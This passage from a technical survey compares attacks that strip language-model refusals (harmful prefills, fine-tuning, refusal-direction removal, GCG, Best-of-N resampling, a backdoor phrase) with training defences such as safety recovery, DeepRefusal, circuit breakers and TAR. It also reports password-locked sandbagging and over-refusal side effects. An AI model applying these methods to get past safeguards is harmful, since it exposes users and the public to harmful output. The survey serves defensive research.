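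Ten gradient steps on the database task raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 13.6%, and a full run of more than 600 steps raised it only to 14.9%. On the summaries, the rate was 22.1% after ten steps and 25.5% after the full run. The first ten steps therefore accounted for 86% to 90% of the increase. This strongly suggests that the early steps matter, but it doesn't establish that the first tokens link the benign training to the lost refusals.

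### Incomplete learning at later positions

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) describe shallow alignment as safety training that began at every token position but finished only at the early ones. They argue that the training signal weakens with position because early tokens sit at the end of short chains of computation, while later ones depend on a long context that dilutes their gradients. Early tokens also affect every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. They make this argument in words, while Young and Lyu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through theorems with different assumptions.

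On Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, they found the same shape of curve that Qi and colleagues had seen. The divergence between the chat model and its pretrained version was about 1.8 at the first tokens and about 0.5 by the twentieth. KL divergence sums over the whole vocabulary, however, and so hides which tokens account for it. To find them, Bach and colleagues define **base-favoured tokens** as those to which the pretrained model gives a higher probability than the safety-trained one:

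$$\mathcal{B}_t = \{\, v : \pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) > \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\}$$

The number of such tokens was about 45 at the first positions of harmful answers and 30 at the first positions of harmless ones. From the fifteenth position on, the numbers were about 35 and 25. Most of the tokens were formatting: line breaks, brackets, quotation marks and the end-of-text marker.

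Bach and colleagues read these tokens as places where safety training did not finish its work, but the definition doesn't quite support that. Probabilities add up to 1, so wherever two models differ, some tokens must be more likely under the pretrained one. A harmful word that safety training had successfully suppressed would count as base-favoured too. The count was also highest at the first positions, where safety training changed the model most. Like the divergence, it seems to track how much the two models differ. Some of that difference may come from the change of release, because Bach and colleagues compared pretrained Llama-3.1-8B with the chat version of the earlier Llama 3.

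Their intervention gives better evidence. While Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote its answer, they lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured, in proportion to the gap between the two models. This in effect amplifies whatever safety training did at each position. The intervention cut the success rate of four-token prefills from 47.5% to 0.2%. Scores on nine tests of general ability mostly moved by a point or two, although ToxiGen fell from 53.3 to 48.6. So safety training had an effect in the right direction at the later positions, but it was too weak to matter.

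Bach and colleagues then trained the same push into the weights by having each model imitate an exaggerated version of itself, with a penalty on the 100 tokens the base model favoured most. They tested the resulting models against prefills and against benign fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers.

| Model | Prefill success, original | Prefill success, retrained | Harmful after benign fine-tuning, original | Harmful after benign fine-tuning, retrained |
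| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% | 25.3% | 12.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% | 24.7% | 13.8% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% | 10.7% | 4.7% |

Both weaknesses shrank on all four models, as expected if they share a cause. But benign fine-tuning is a mild test. Its data contain no harmful answers and put no direct pressure on the continuation, so the results provide little evidence about robustness to an attacker who trains on harmful answers.

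Two newer training methods show that the divergence need not be concentrated in the first tokens. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model first assesses a request and then reaches a decision. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned versions is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and fades afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains a model to reason about safety, reports a divergence from the pretrained model that stays high throughout the answer on safety data and low on general data. Designers can therefore choose where training places the divergence, but a high divergence shows only that two models differ.

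### Signals of harm deep in an answer

When a model continues a harmful answer, its internal state may no longer represent the harm, or may still represent it without this affecting the output. To find out which, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) examined the hidden states, the lists of numbers the network computes for each token at each layer, in *Any-Depth Alignment*.

Safety training is still shallow in newer models. A harmful prefill of 25 tokens cut refusals on one standard test set from nearly 100% to below 10%, even on gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model from 2025. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from the same year, refused less than a quarter of the time after a 100-token prefill. An answer counted as a refusal if a stock refusal phrase appeared in the 50 tokens after the prefill, so these figures are not attack success rates.

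Chat software places a short marker between the user's request and the model's answer. Safety training teaches the model to begin its refusals right after this marker. Zhang and colleagues inserted the marker again in the middle of an answer and read the hidden state at that point. For comparison, they read the hidden state at the last token the model had processed. They trained a linear probe on each set of states, which is a classifier that separates harmful from harmless cases with one flat boundary. They sampled answers of up to 500 tokens at every 25th token, which gave 600,000 training examples.

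The probe was right more than 99.5% of the time at the inserted marker across the model families tested, and clearly less accurate at the last ordinary token. In a two-dimensional plot of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's states, harmful and harmless answers overlapped at the start. As the answers grew longer, they separated at the marker but became more entangled at the ordinary tokens. The information about harm is therefore present deep into the answer, but it is easy to read only at the position where the model learned to refuse.

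The inserted marker can also restore refusal. Zhang and colleagues stopped the answer at intervals, added the marker and let the model write up to 20 more tokens to see whether it refused. After 500 harmful tokens, Gemma-2-9B refused at most 1.3% of the time without the marker and 79% to 94% of the time with it, depending on the test set. The probe stopped at least 99.7% of the answers. On a small DeepSeek reasoning model, the marker worked less well but the probe stayed near 100%, so harm was still detectable in the model's internal states when it did not refuse.

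Something similar can appear in the text a model writes. When Bach and colleagues prefilled Qwen-3-8B's answers with harmful openings, the model reasoned explicitly about safety in 145 of 384 answers, but 136 of those 145 were still harmful.

Part of the probe's accuracy may come from recognizing one model's style. All the harmful answers in its training data came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to stop refusing, and the harmless ones came from two public collections. The harmful prefills in the later tests came from the same GPT model. But the probe also caught harmful answers that models wrote themselves after adversarial prompts, which suggests that style isn't the whole explanation. It cut the average success rate of four such attacks on Gemma-2-9B from 76.5% to 2.0%.

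They then fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B with LoRA for up to 1,000 steps and checked whether the signal remained. After benign fine-tuning on Alpaca, another set of ordinary instructions, the probe stopped more than 99% of answers that began with a 100-token harmful prefill. After harmful fine-tuning, it stopped about 90% on Gemma-2 and nearly all on Llama-2. The signal was less reliable against adversarial prompts. AutoDAN, which searches automatically for readable prompts that defeat refusals, got past the probe on Gemma-2 in 2% to 4% of cases before fine-tuning. That rose to 34% after 100 steps of benign fine-tuning and 50% after 500. After harmful fine-tuning, the highest rate was 20%. On Llama-2, no attack got past the probe in more than 18% of cases after either kind of fine-tuning.

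So fine-tuning can remove much of a model's refusing behaviour while leaving most of its internal signal of harm in place, and prefills do the same within a single answer. In this respect the two weaknesses look alike. A company that runs the model on its own computers could therefore use a probe to help defend against both attacks. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, like other filters, a probe does not help with open weights. They also did not test an attacker who fine-tunes the model to hide the signal.

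### The same tokens, different remedies

Qi and colleagues trace both weaknesses to the first tokens, but they tried a separate remedy for each. They used safety recovery examples against prefills and a constrained loss, which holds the first five tokens close to their original distribution, against fine-tuning. They also note that safety may have other kinds of depth besides depth in tokens, including whether a model stays safe after further training. A divergence curve measures depth in tokens. Because it is computed at fixed weights, it doesn't measure how quickly further training would reduce the divergence.

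Two kinds of fine-tuning can need different remedies even when they act on the same tokens. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues changed only the start of training, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps to keep the earliest updates small. The table gives the share of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Fine-tuning data | Before | Normal start | Gradual start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
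| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.8% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.3% |
| Teaching the model to be absolutely obedient | 0% | 79.5% | 44.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.5% | 88.9% | 89.4% |

The gradual start removed most of the damage from the two benign tasks, and the models learned those tasks just as well. It did not protect against the 100 harmful examples, although the large early gradients fall on the first tokens in both cases. The lost refusals after benign training are a side effect of abrupt updates, so smaller updates avoid them. But every step on harmful data pushes the model towards the harmful opening, so a slow start only delays the damage.

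Bach and colleagues' results on four original models support the same conclusion. Prefilling succeeded least often by far on Llama-2-7B-Chat, at 23.0%, but after benign fine-tuning that model gave harmful answers 21.4% of the time, nearly as often as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Prefilling succeeded most often on Qwen-3-8B, at 96.1%, yet that model was least affected by fine-tuning, at 10.7%. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but if shallowness alone caused both weaknesses, the model most vulnerable to prefilling should not have been the least vulnerable to fine-tuning.

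## Models trained to recover from harmful openings, and what fine-tuning does to them

Ordinary safety training gives a model almost no practice at recovering once an answer has started to go wrong. Qi and colleagues added that practice by putting harmful openings in the training data. In an experiment reported in their appendix, they then fine-tuned the resulting model on the same data that had undone the original model's safety training. There are almost no comparable experiments for the later methods in this section.

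### The safety recovery objective

A **safety recovery example** combines a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training text is the request, then the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, then the refusal, which cuts in wherever the harmful text stops, often in the middle of a sentence. Only the refusal's tokens count towards the loss, so the model learns to write $r$ after $h_{\le k}$ but does not learn to write $h$. A second term covers ordinary requests $x'$ with answers $y'$:

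$$\min_\theta\;\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,h,r)\sim D_H,\;k\sim \mathcal{P}_k}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] \;+\; (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{(x',y')\sim D_B}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Qi and colleagues set $k$ to 0 half the time, which is plain refusal training, and otherwise drew it uniformly from 1 to 100. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2, so ordinary requests carry 80% of the weight, and plain refusals and recoveries carry 10% each.

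The safety set $D_H$ has only 256 examples. Most of the requests came from an earlier collection of attempts to provoke harmful answers, and none overlapped with the test sets. Llama-2-7B-Chat wrote the refusals, and a copy of it that no longer refused wrote the harmful answers. The benign set $D_B$ pairs harmless requests from the Alpaca collection with the original model's answers, so any drift in everyday behaviour raises the loss.

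The training run took only 160 gradient steps, which is ten passes over the safety set with 16 safety examples and 64 benign ones in each batch. About 1,280 of the safety examples in that run contained a harmful opening, or roughly 13 for each value of $k$.

The worked example shows why so little data can have an effect. When the training text supplies the harmful opening, the loss is $-\log(1-c)$, where $c$ is again the probability of continuing harmfully after it. The gradient on the log-odds of continuing harmfully is $c$, so for the shallow model it is 0.95, compared with 0.0005 under ordinary training.

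### What recovery training gains while the weights stay fixed

The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat before and after recovery training. GCG is an automated search for text that, when added to a request, makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing.

| Attack | Original | Recovery-trained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
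| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Decoding manipulation, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Decoding manipulation, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |

For the decoding attack, Qi and colleagues tried 20 temperatures, nine values of top-k and 20 values of top-p, drawing one answer at each setting and keeping the most harmful. If they varied one parameter at a time, that makes 49 answers per request, so the test combines decoding manipulation with resampling.

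A single objective helps against all of these attacks because each depends on $c$, the probability that the model continues harmfully after a harmful opening, and the objective lowers $c$. After a prefill, a low $c$ is the only protection. Looser sampling raises $a$, the probability of a harmful opening, but the answer must still continue harmfully. An attacker who resamples needs a number of tries roughly proportional to $1/(ac)$, so cutting $c$ from 57.0% to 4.5% means the attack takes about 13 times as many tries.

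After recovery training, prefilling still succeeds on 4.5% of tries, so an attacker needs 16 tries for an even chance of a harmful answer if all requests are equally vulnerable. The training also cut GCG's success rate on the 330 requests by only about half. The text GCG adds to a request stays in the model's context while it writes, and the recovery examples contained nothing like that text, so the low $c$ learned in training probably does not fully carry over.

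A more basic gap is that recovery training makes a refusal very likely after a harmful opening but does not control how the other tokens are ranked. Suppose the refusing token has a probability of 99% and the harmful token that the pretrained model would have written has 0.5%. Ordinary sampling would rarely pick the harmful token, but someone running their own copy of the model can look at the ranked list and pick it every time. *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* presents an attack that chooses harmful tokens from the top 20 candidates at each step and extracts harmful answers from recovery-trained models. The attacker doesn't need to know the answer beforehand, because the candidates come from the model.

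The same paper proposes PRESTO, which adds a training penalty on the attention a model gives to harmful prefill tokens. Attention is how a model draws on earlier tokens, and the idea seems to be that a model which largely ignores a prefill will continue much as it would have without one. Under the rank attack, PRESTO improved the average StrongREJECT score by a factor of up to 4.7 across three open models. This result is for fixed weights. Someone who later fine-tunes the model on harmful data would not include the penalty, so nothing in the objective would keep that attention low.

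Results also depend on which openings a model trains on, and later work uses a wider range of them. *INSEP* (2026), mainly a defence against abliteration, draws from 86 agreeable openers in different styles, including headings, numbered steps and code blocks. Each harmful request gets a new opener at every training step, and the tests use openers not used in training. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) builds 23 prefills per request from the strategies that Struppek and colleagues catalogued, and trains the model to respond to a prefilled request as it would to the plain one. It measures compliance with the prefill minus compliance without it. A score close to zero counts as good, but a model that already complies without a prefill can also get one.

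Recovery training can also make a model refuse too much. Qi and colleagues saw only a small drop in win rate, from 51.8% to 49.5%, in head-to-head comparisons with an older OpenAI model. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, tested the method on more models and found larger drops in how often some of them answered 50 harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Llama-2-7B answered 72% of these requests before recovery training and 30% after it, and Llama-3-8B went from 98% to 26%. Qwen2.5-14B showed no drop, answering 94% before and 98% after.

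### Fine-tuning the recovery-trained model

The fine-tuning tests used three hostile datasets and three ordinary ones. Two of the hostile sets had undone the original model's safety training: the 100 harmful examples and the identity-shifting examples, which teach absolute obedience. The third planted a backdoor by training the model to answer harmful requests only when a secret phrase appeared. The last column shows how many times smaller the odds of a harmful answer were in the recovery-trained model.

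| Fine-tuning data | Original model | Recovery-trained model | Odds reduced by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 55.2% | 6.5 |
| Identity shifting | 79.5% | 53.9% | 3.3 |
| Backdoor, with the phrase | 90.9% | 80.0% | 2.5 |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 2.1% | 14 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.8% | 4.6 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 0.9% | 3.8 |

Recovery training removed 91% of the harm that followed fine-tuning on summaries, but only 38% of the harm that followed fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples. The recovery-trained model learned the three ordinary tasks as well as the original did.

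The formula $P(H) \approx ac$ accounts for much of this. The summaries contain no harmful answers, so fine-tuning on them mostly damages the refusing openings, which raises $a$. Recovery training had cut $c$ to about 8% of its old value, judging by the 40-token prefills (4.5% against 57.0%). If fine-tuning on summaries raised $a$ equally in both models and left $c$ alone, the recovery-trained model's harm rate should be about 8% of 23.4%, or 1.8%. The measured rate is 2.1%. For database queries, the same calculation gives 1.2% but the measured rate is 3.8%, so fine-tuning on that task probably raised $c$ as well.

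The harmful examples must have raised $c$ from under 5% to at least about 55%, because 55.2% of answers were harmful and that share cannot exceed $c$, apart from the rare answers that open with a refusal and turn harmful later. As in the worked example, training on whole harmful answers also changed the continuation, and the model largely lost the safe continuation it had taken 160 steps to learn.

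Identity shifting fits this explanation less well. Its examples teach obedience and agreeable openings, not harmful content, yet more than half of the answers were harmful after fine-tuning, so $c$ must have risen there too. General training in obedience apparently overrides the learned tendency to recover from a harmful opening. Harmless-looking data therefore doesn't guarantee that recovery training will survive fine-tuning.

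The contrast looks smaller in the odds column. Recovery training cut the odds by a factor of 6.5 for fine-tuning on harmful examples, more than for database queries or mathematics. It gave the model a broadly similar head start against most of the datasets in log-odds, the scale on which gradient steps act in the worked example. That head start is enough to absorb benign fine-tuning, which disturbs the model once, almost entirely in the first ten steps, but an attacker keeps pushing the model in the same direction for as long as training lasts.

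The deep model's head start lasted longer than the worked example suggests. In that example, the deep model trailed the shallow one by about one step, and both would have been almost fully harmful after the 25 passes over the data that Qi and colleagues used. The measured gap after 25 passes was 34 percentage points, which is real extra resistance that the two-parameter example does not explain. But the experiment covers one small model at one learning rate and reports only the end point, so it does not show whether more training would have closed the gap. At a rate of 55.2%, an attacker who can ask twice would get a harmful answer to about 80% of requests, if the two tries are independent.

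Raising the learning rate gradually at the start helped protect the recovery-trained model against benign drift, as it had the original model. Harm after training on summaries fell to 0.6%, but harm after training on the 100 harmful examples stayed at 51.5%. Combining recovery training with the constrained loss gave no consistent gain over the constrained loss alone.

### Training with the refusal direction removed

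Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse while the direction that abliteration deletes is missing. Their method, DeepRefusal, first finds the refusal direction $\hat{r}$ and then removes it at random during training. For the activation $h_t^{(l)}$ at layer $l$ and token $t$,

$$h_t^{(l)\prime} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top} h_t^{(l)}$$

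where $Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are independent coin flips that come up 1 with probability 0.5. On average, a quarter of the positions lose their refusal component in each training pass. The loss is the recovery objective, computed on these damaged activations, with harmful openings of 20 to 25 tokens.

Xie and colleagues also trained models with only one of the two ingredients, so their results show what each contributes. The figures are attack success rates on Llama-3-8B.

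| Training | Prefill | Refusal direction removed | GCG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the released model | 86.8% | 92.5% | 24% |
| Refusals only | 82.7% | 83.5% | 62% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.0% | 77.7% | 50% |
| Refusals with the direction ablated | 83.7% | 0.0% | 50% |
| Both | 0.4% | 0.2% | 2% |

Training on harmful openings stopped prefills but did little against removal of the refusal direction. Training with that direction ablated stopped its removal but did nothing against prefills. In another comparison, the paper gives 3.3% instead of 0.2% for the model trained with both, which does not change the pattern. Only the combination stopped GCG, although the GCG results are noisy. Qi and colleagues report that GCG sometimes fails to converge, and they ran it ten times per model and kept the three most successful runs.

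The form of the examples also matters when they are put in the prompt, with no training. Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this defense in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*. When the examples were plain refusals, the success rate of a six-token prefill attack on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 73.1% to 88.8%, as measured by a test that looks for refusal phrases. When the examples began by agreeing and then refused after a "however", the rate fell to 4.4%. The attack still succeeded 60.8% of the time on Mistral-7B, and most models began to refuse harmless requests too.

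Training without the refusal direction gives no protection against prefills. A model that practises refusing under ablation only from the first token learns a second way to open with a refusal, but a prefill skips the opening. This is true even though *J-Anchor* (2026) finds that the refusal signal fades across a prefill much faster than the signal of harm. The paper's defence substantially lowers attack success on four models, but it does so by restoring the missing part of the refusal signal while the model runs, not by teaching the model to refuse without it.

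Xie and colleagues put fine-tuning attacks outside the scope of their paper. The method also has drawbacks when the weights are not changed. On Llama-3-8B, adding ablation to recovery training raised the share of harmless requests refused from 20.0% to 28.5%. On Llama-2-7B, attacks that removed the refusal direction still succeeded 36.9% of the time.

### Fail-closed alignment

Coalson and Hong object that DeepRefusal only hardens a single mechanism. They call current models fail-open, because the failure of one component leads to compliance. Their alternative is to train several refusal mechanisms, any of which is enough by itself. Training runs in ten rounds. In round $k$ they search for a direction $r_k$ whose removal stops the current model from refusing. They then remove the span of all the directions found so far and train the model to refuse anyway:

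$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t}\log \pi_\theta\big(y_t \mid x, y_{<t};\; h - Q_kQ_k^{\top}h\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\theta_0} \parallel \pi_\theta\big)$$

The columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span $r_1,\dots,r_k$. The first sum is over refusals of harmful requests. The second is over answers to harmless requests, computed without ablation, and keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Coalson and Hong set $\lambda$ to 1.

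The redundancy appears to be real. On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from 0% to 1%. In a variant of the method that removes only the newest direction in each round, the rate rose to 97%. Across five models and six kinds of adversarial prompt, the attack success rate averaged 1.6% for the full method, compared with 11.1% for recovery training and 3.3% for DeepRefusal.

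The results against prefills are much less even. With openings of 5 to 25 tokens, the average attack success rate fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. Three of the five models stayed at or below 5.5%, but Llama-3-8B gave harmful answers 83.5% to 87.5% of the time. Xie and colleagues found a similar rate, 83.7%, when they trained the same model with a different ablation method and no harmful openings, and tested it on different requests. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills.

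Their tests cover prompts, prefills, repeated tries and the removal of directions, but not attacks that train the weights further. Redundancy helps against an attacker who must find and remove refusal mechanisms one at a time. But a gradient step on harmful answers changes every weight that makes those answers unlikely, so several mechanisms may weaken together. It is not known whether ten mechanisms take noticeably longer to undo than one, but a simple fine-tuning run could test this.

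### Circuit breakers and latent adversarial training

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) does not teach refusals at all. Its method, representation rerouting, changes the hidden states that a model produces while it processes harmful text. If $h_{\theta_0}$ is the hidden state in the original model and $h_\theta$ the one in the model under training, the objective is, in simplified form,

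$$\lambda_s \max\big(0,\; \cos(h_\theta(x_s), h_{\theta_0}(x_s))\big) \;+\; \lambda_r \,\big\|h_\theta(x_r) - h_{\theta_0}(x_r)\big\|$$

for harmful text $x_s$ and ordinary text $x_r$. The first term pushes the states for harmful text away from where they used to point, and the second keeps the states for ordinary text in place. Because the first term applies throughout a harmful answer, the defence does not depend on how the answer begins. A model that starts down a harmful path tends to produce gibberish.

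In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, circuit breakers cut the success rate of prefill attacks from 86.8% to 0.6% on Llama-3-8B and from 30.1% to 5.4% on Llama-2-7B. Removing the refusal direction worked 1.2% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 66.0% on Llama-2-7B. Xie and colleagues also report that accuracy on school mathematics fell from 75.44% to 42.84% on Llama-3-8B, but the lower figure is doubtful. The circuit-breaker versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B are listed with identical scores, 58.82 for general knowledge and 42.84 for mathematics. These scores are close to those of the undefended Mistral-7B, so one row looks like a copy of the other.

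The closest thing to a fine-tuning test is in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), which studies a different problem, models that hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. When the researchers added representation rerouting to such a password lock, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden ability. Copying in activations from a reference, which had recovered 99% with the password lock alone, failed completely. The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password stayed within 0.04 of the original model's. The rerouting was contained in a small add-on matrix, and removing that matrix restored the plain password lock.

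This result is encouraging for circuit breakers, but it concerns performance on multiple-choice questions, not refusals of harmful requests. Someone who fine-tunes a refusing model also has a different goal, since any fluent harmful answer counts as success. A defence distributed as a separate add-on stops working once a user deletes it, so the developer of an open-weight model would have to merge it into the weights.

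*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) makes the attack part of each training step. An inner search looks for a small change $\delta$ to the model's activations that makes a harmful answer $h$ as likely as possible. An outer step then trains the weights to refuse despite that change:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x;\, \delta^*)\big], \qquad \delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} \log \pi_\theta(h \mid x;\, \delta)$$

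On Llama-3-8B, this training reduced the success rate of prefill attacks to 0.0%. It gave almost no protection against removing the refusal direction, which still worked 91.0% of the time in tests by Xie and colleagues and 51.5% of the time in tests by Coalson and Hong. Requests disguised as programming tasks succeeded 49.2% of the time.

Neither of the two comparisons includes a fine-tuned version of any of these models, so they don't test whether this kind of training also protects against fine-tuning. It might, because changing the weights changes the activations, and the model was trained to refuse under altered activations. But that training covered only changes smaller than $\epsilon$. An attacker's fine-tuning has no such limit, and it also changes the weights that learned to compensate.

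### How the same defences fare against repeated tries

None of these training objectives includes the number of tries, so they protect against resampling only by lowering the chance of harm on a single try. Coalson and Hong measured this protection with Best-of-N, an attack that sends a harmful request thousands of times with random changes to spelling and capitalisation. The table gives the share of requests that had produced at least one harmful answer after 1,200 and after 7,200 tries. Continuous adversarial training is similar to latent adversarial training, but it alters the embeddings of the input words instead of the activations.

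| Training | Llama-2-7B, 1,200 tries | Llama-2-7B, 7,200 tries | Gemma-2-2B, 1,200 tries | Gemma-2-2B, 7,200 tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None added | 91.4% | 98.0% | 73.9% | 82.0% |
| Safety recovery | 40.7% | 58.0% | 7.8% | 12.0% |
| Continuous adversarial | 17.3% | 22.0% | 32.9% | 48.0% |
| Latent adversarial | 9.6% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 10.0% |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 24.0% | 1.3% | 8.0% |
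| Fail-closed | 8.4% | 14.0% | 7.5% | 12.0% |

Safety recovery is the weakest of the defences on Llama-2-7B, even though prefills succeeded against it on that model only 0.2% of the time in tests by Xie and colleagues. Low $c$ after an obviously harmful opening evidently does not guarantee low $c$ after thousands of oddly spelled requests. The differences on Gemma-2-2B are small. Every figure at 7,200 tries is a multiple of 2%, as it would be with 50 requests, so a gap of two points may come from a single request.

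The growth with the number of tries is slower than the formula $1-(1-p)^n$ predicts. If every request had the same chance $p$, recovery-trained Llama-2-7B would go from 40.7% at 1,200 tries to about 96% at 7,200. It reached 58.0%. Some requests give way fairly quickly and others almost never do. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by treating $p$ as unknown and drawing it from a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1:

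$$\mathrm{ASR}(N) = 1 - \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[(1-p)^N\big]$$

Two models with the same average success rate of 1% per try can behave very differently over many tries. If every request has exactly a 1% chance per try, at least one of 100 tries succeeds for 63% of requests. If the risk is concentrated in a few requests, for instance following a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, the figure is about 22%. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that success rates also flatten in practice, with most of the increase coming in the move from a few samples to a moderate number.

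Repeated tries also need to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) says this variation can come only from randomness in the prompt or in the model or its defence. Without either, 7,200 tries give no more information than one. The paper recommends reporting how many distinct answers the tries produced. In its own main tests, 97% to 100% of the answers were distinct.

The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate as much as the defence does. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), the researchers sent 50 unchanged harmful requests 100 times each at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running models locally. A check for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful attacks. Two other automatic judges counted 80% and 50%, and the researchers counted about 42% when they read the responses themselves. A phrase check would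 be especially misleading for circuit breakers, because the gibberish they can cause a model to produce contains no refusal phrase and would count as a successful attack.

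## Models trained to resist weight updates, and what prefills do to them

Recovery training teaches a model to withstand prefills, but harmful fine-tuning then undoes much of it. Other researchers have used pre-release training to make models withstand fine-tuning. Two of these defences, TAR and SEAM, have since been tested against prefills as well.

### TAR: rehearsing the attack during training

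Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues introduced TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). They considered an attacker who has the weights and can run 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning, but cannot use a large share of the computing power that pretraining takes.

The method starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training. At each training step it fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 64 steps, as an attacker would, and measures how harmful the copy has become. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. With $\text{attack}(\theta)$ for the weights of the attacked copy, the objective is

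$$\min_\theta\;\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\theta, x) + \|h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_s}(x)\|^2\big]$$

The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is low if the attacked copy still behaves safely. The other term protects general ability. On ordinary text $x$, it adds the usual cross-entropy loss $L$ to a penalty for moving the hidden states $h$ away from those of the starting model $\theta_s$.

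An exact gradient for the first term would require differentiating through all 64 simulated steps. TAR instead computes the gradient at the copy's weights and applies it to the original weights, as if the attack had only added a fixed shift.

The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ strongly affects how well the model resists fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues first tried maximizing the attacker's cross-entropy loss. The model learned to make that loss rise sharply for the first few simulated steps, but the attacker then recovered. Rewarding the attacked copy for spreading its predictions evenly over the vocabulary worked better and eventually held the attacker back at every step. They used that version to keep a model from giving out weapons-related knowledge. For refusals, they used a preference loss, which rewards the attacked copy for making a refusal more probable than a harmful answer to the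 same request.

The knowledge version resisted fine-tuning well on average. On multiple-choice questions related to biosecurity, the undefended Llama-3-8B scored 70.5% and the TAR model scored 24.0%, about the same as guessing. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model averaged 31.3% over 28 attackers, while four other defences averaged between 57% and 60%. In one attack of 1,000 steps, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, and a loss of 7 corresponds to giving the desired token a probability of about one in 1,100. However, the defence reduced accuracy on unrelated subjects from 67.3% to 54.9%, and it failed against the two attackers that used parameter-efficient methods, the family that includes LoRA.

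The gain was much smaller for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% of the time on the ordinary Llama-3-8B. TAR also lowered the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

The same comparison includes a fine-tuning test of circuit breakers, which bears more closely on refusals than the earlier experiment on hidden abilities. After the five attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 84.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, more often than on the model with no added defence. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, prefill attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time on Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers. The two papers used different requests and judges, but that is unlikely to explain why circuit breakers stopped nearly all the prefills and gave no visible protection against fine-tuning.

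### SEAM: making harmful training damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025) introduced SEAM, which lets the attacker's training proceed but makes that training ruin the model's general ability. According to the ICLR 2026 version, *Self-Destructive Language Models*, earlier defences broke under higher learning rates and larger harmful datasets because they left the model as trainable on harmful data as before.

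Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out its training objective. Let $L_h$, $L_b$ and $L_r$ be the cross-entropy losses on harmful answers, ordinary answers and refusals, and let $g_h$ and $g_b$ be the gradients of $L_h$ and $L_b$. The objective is then

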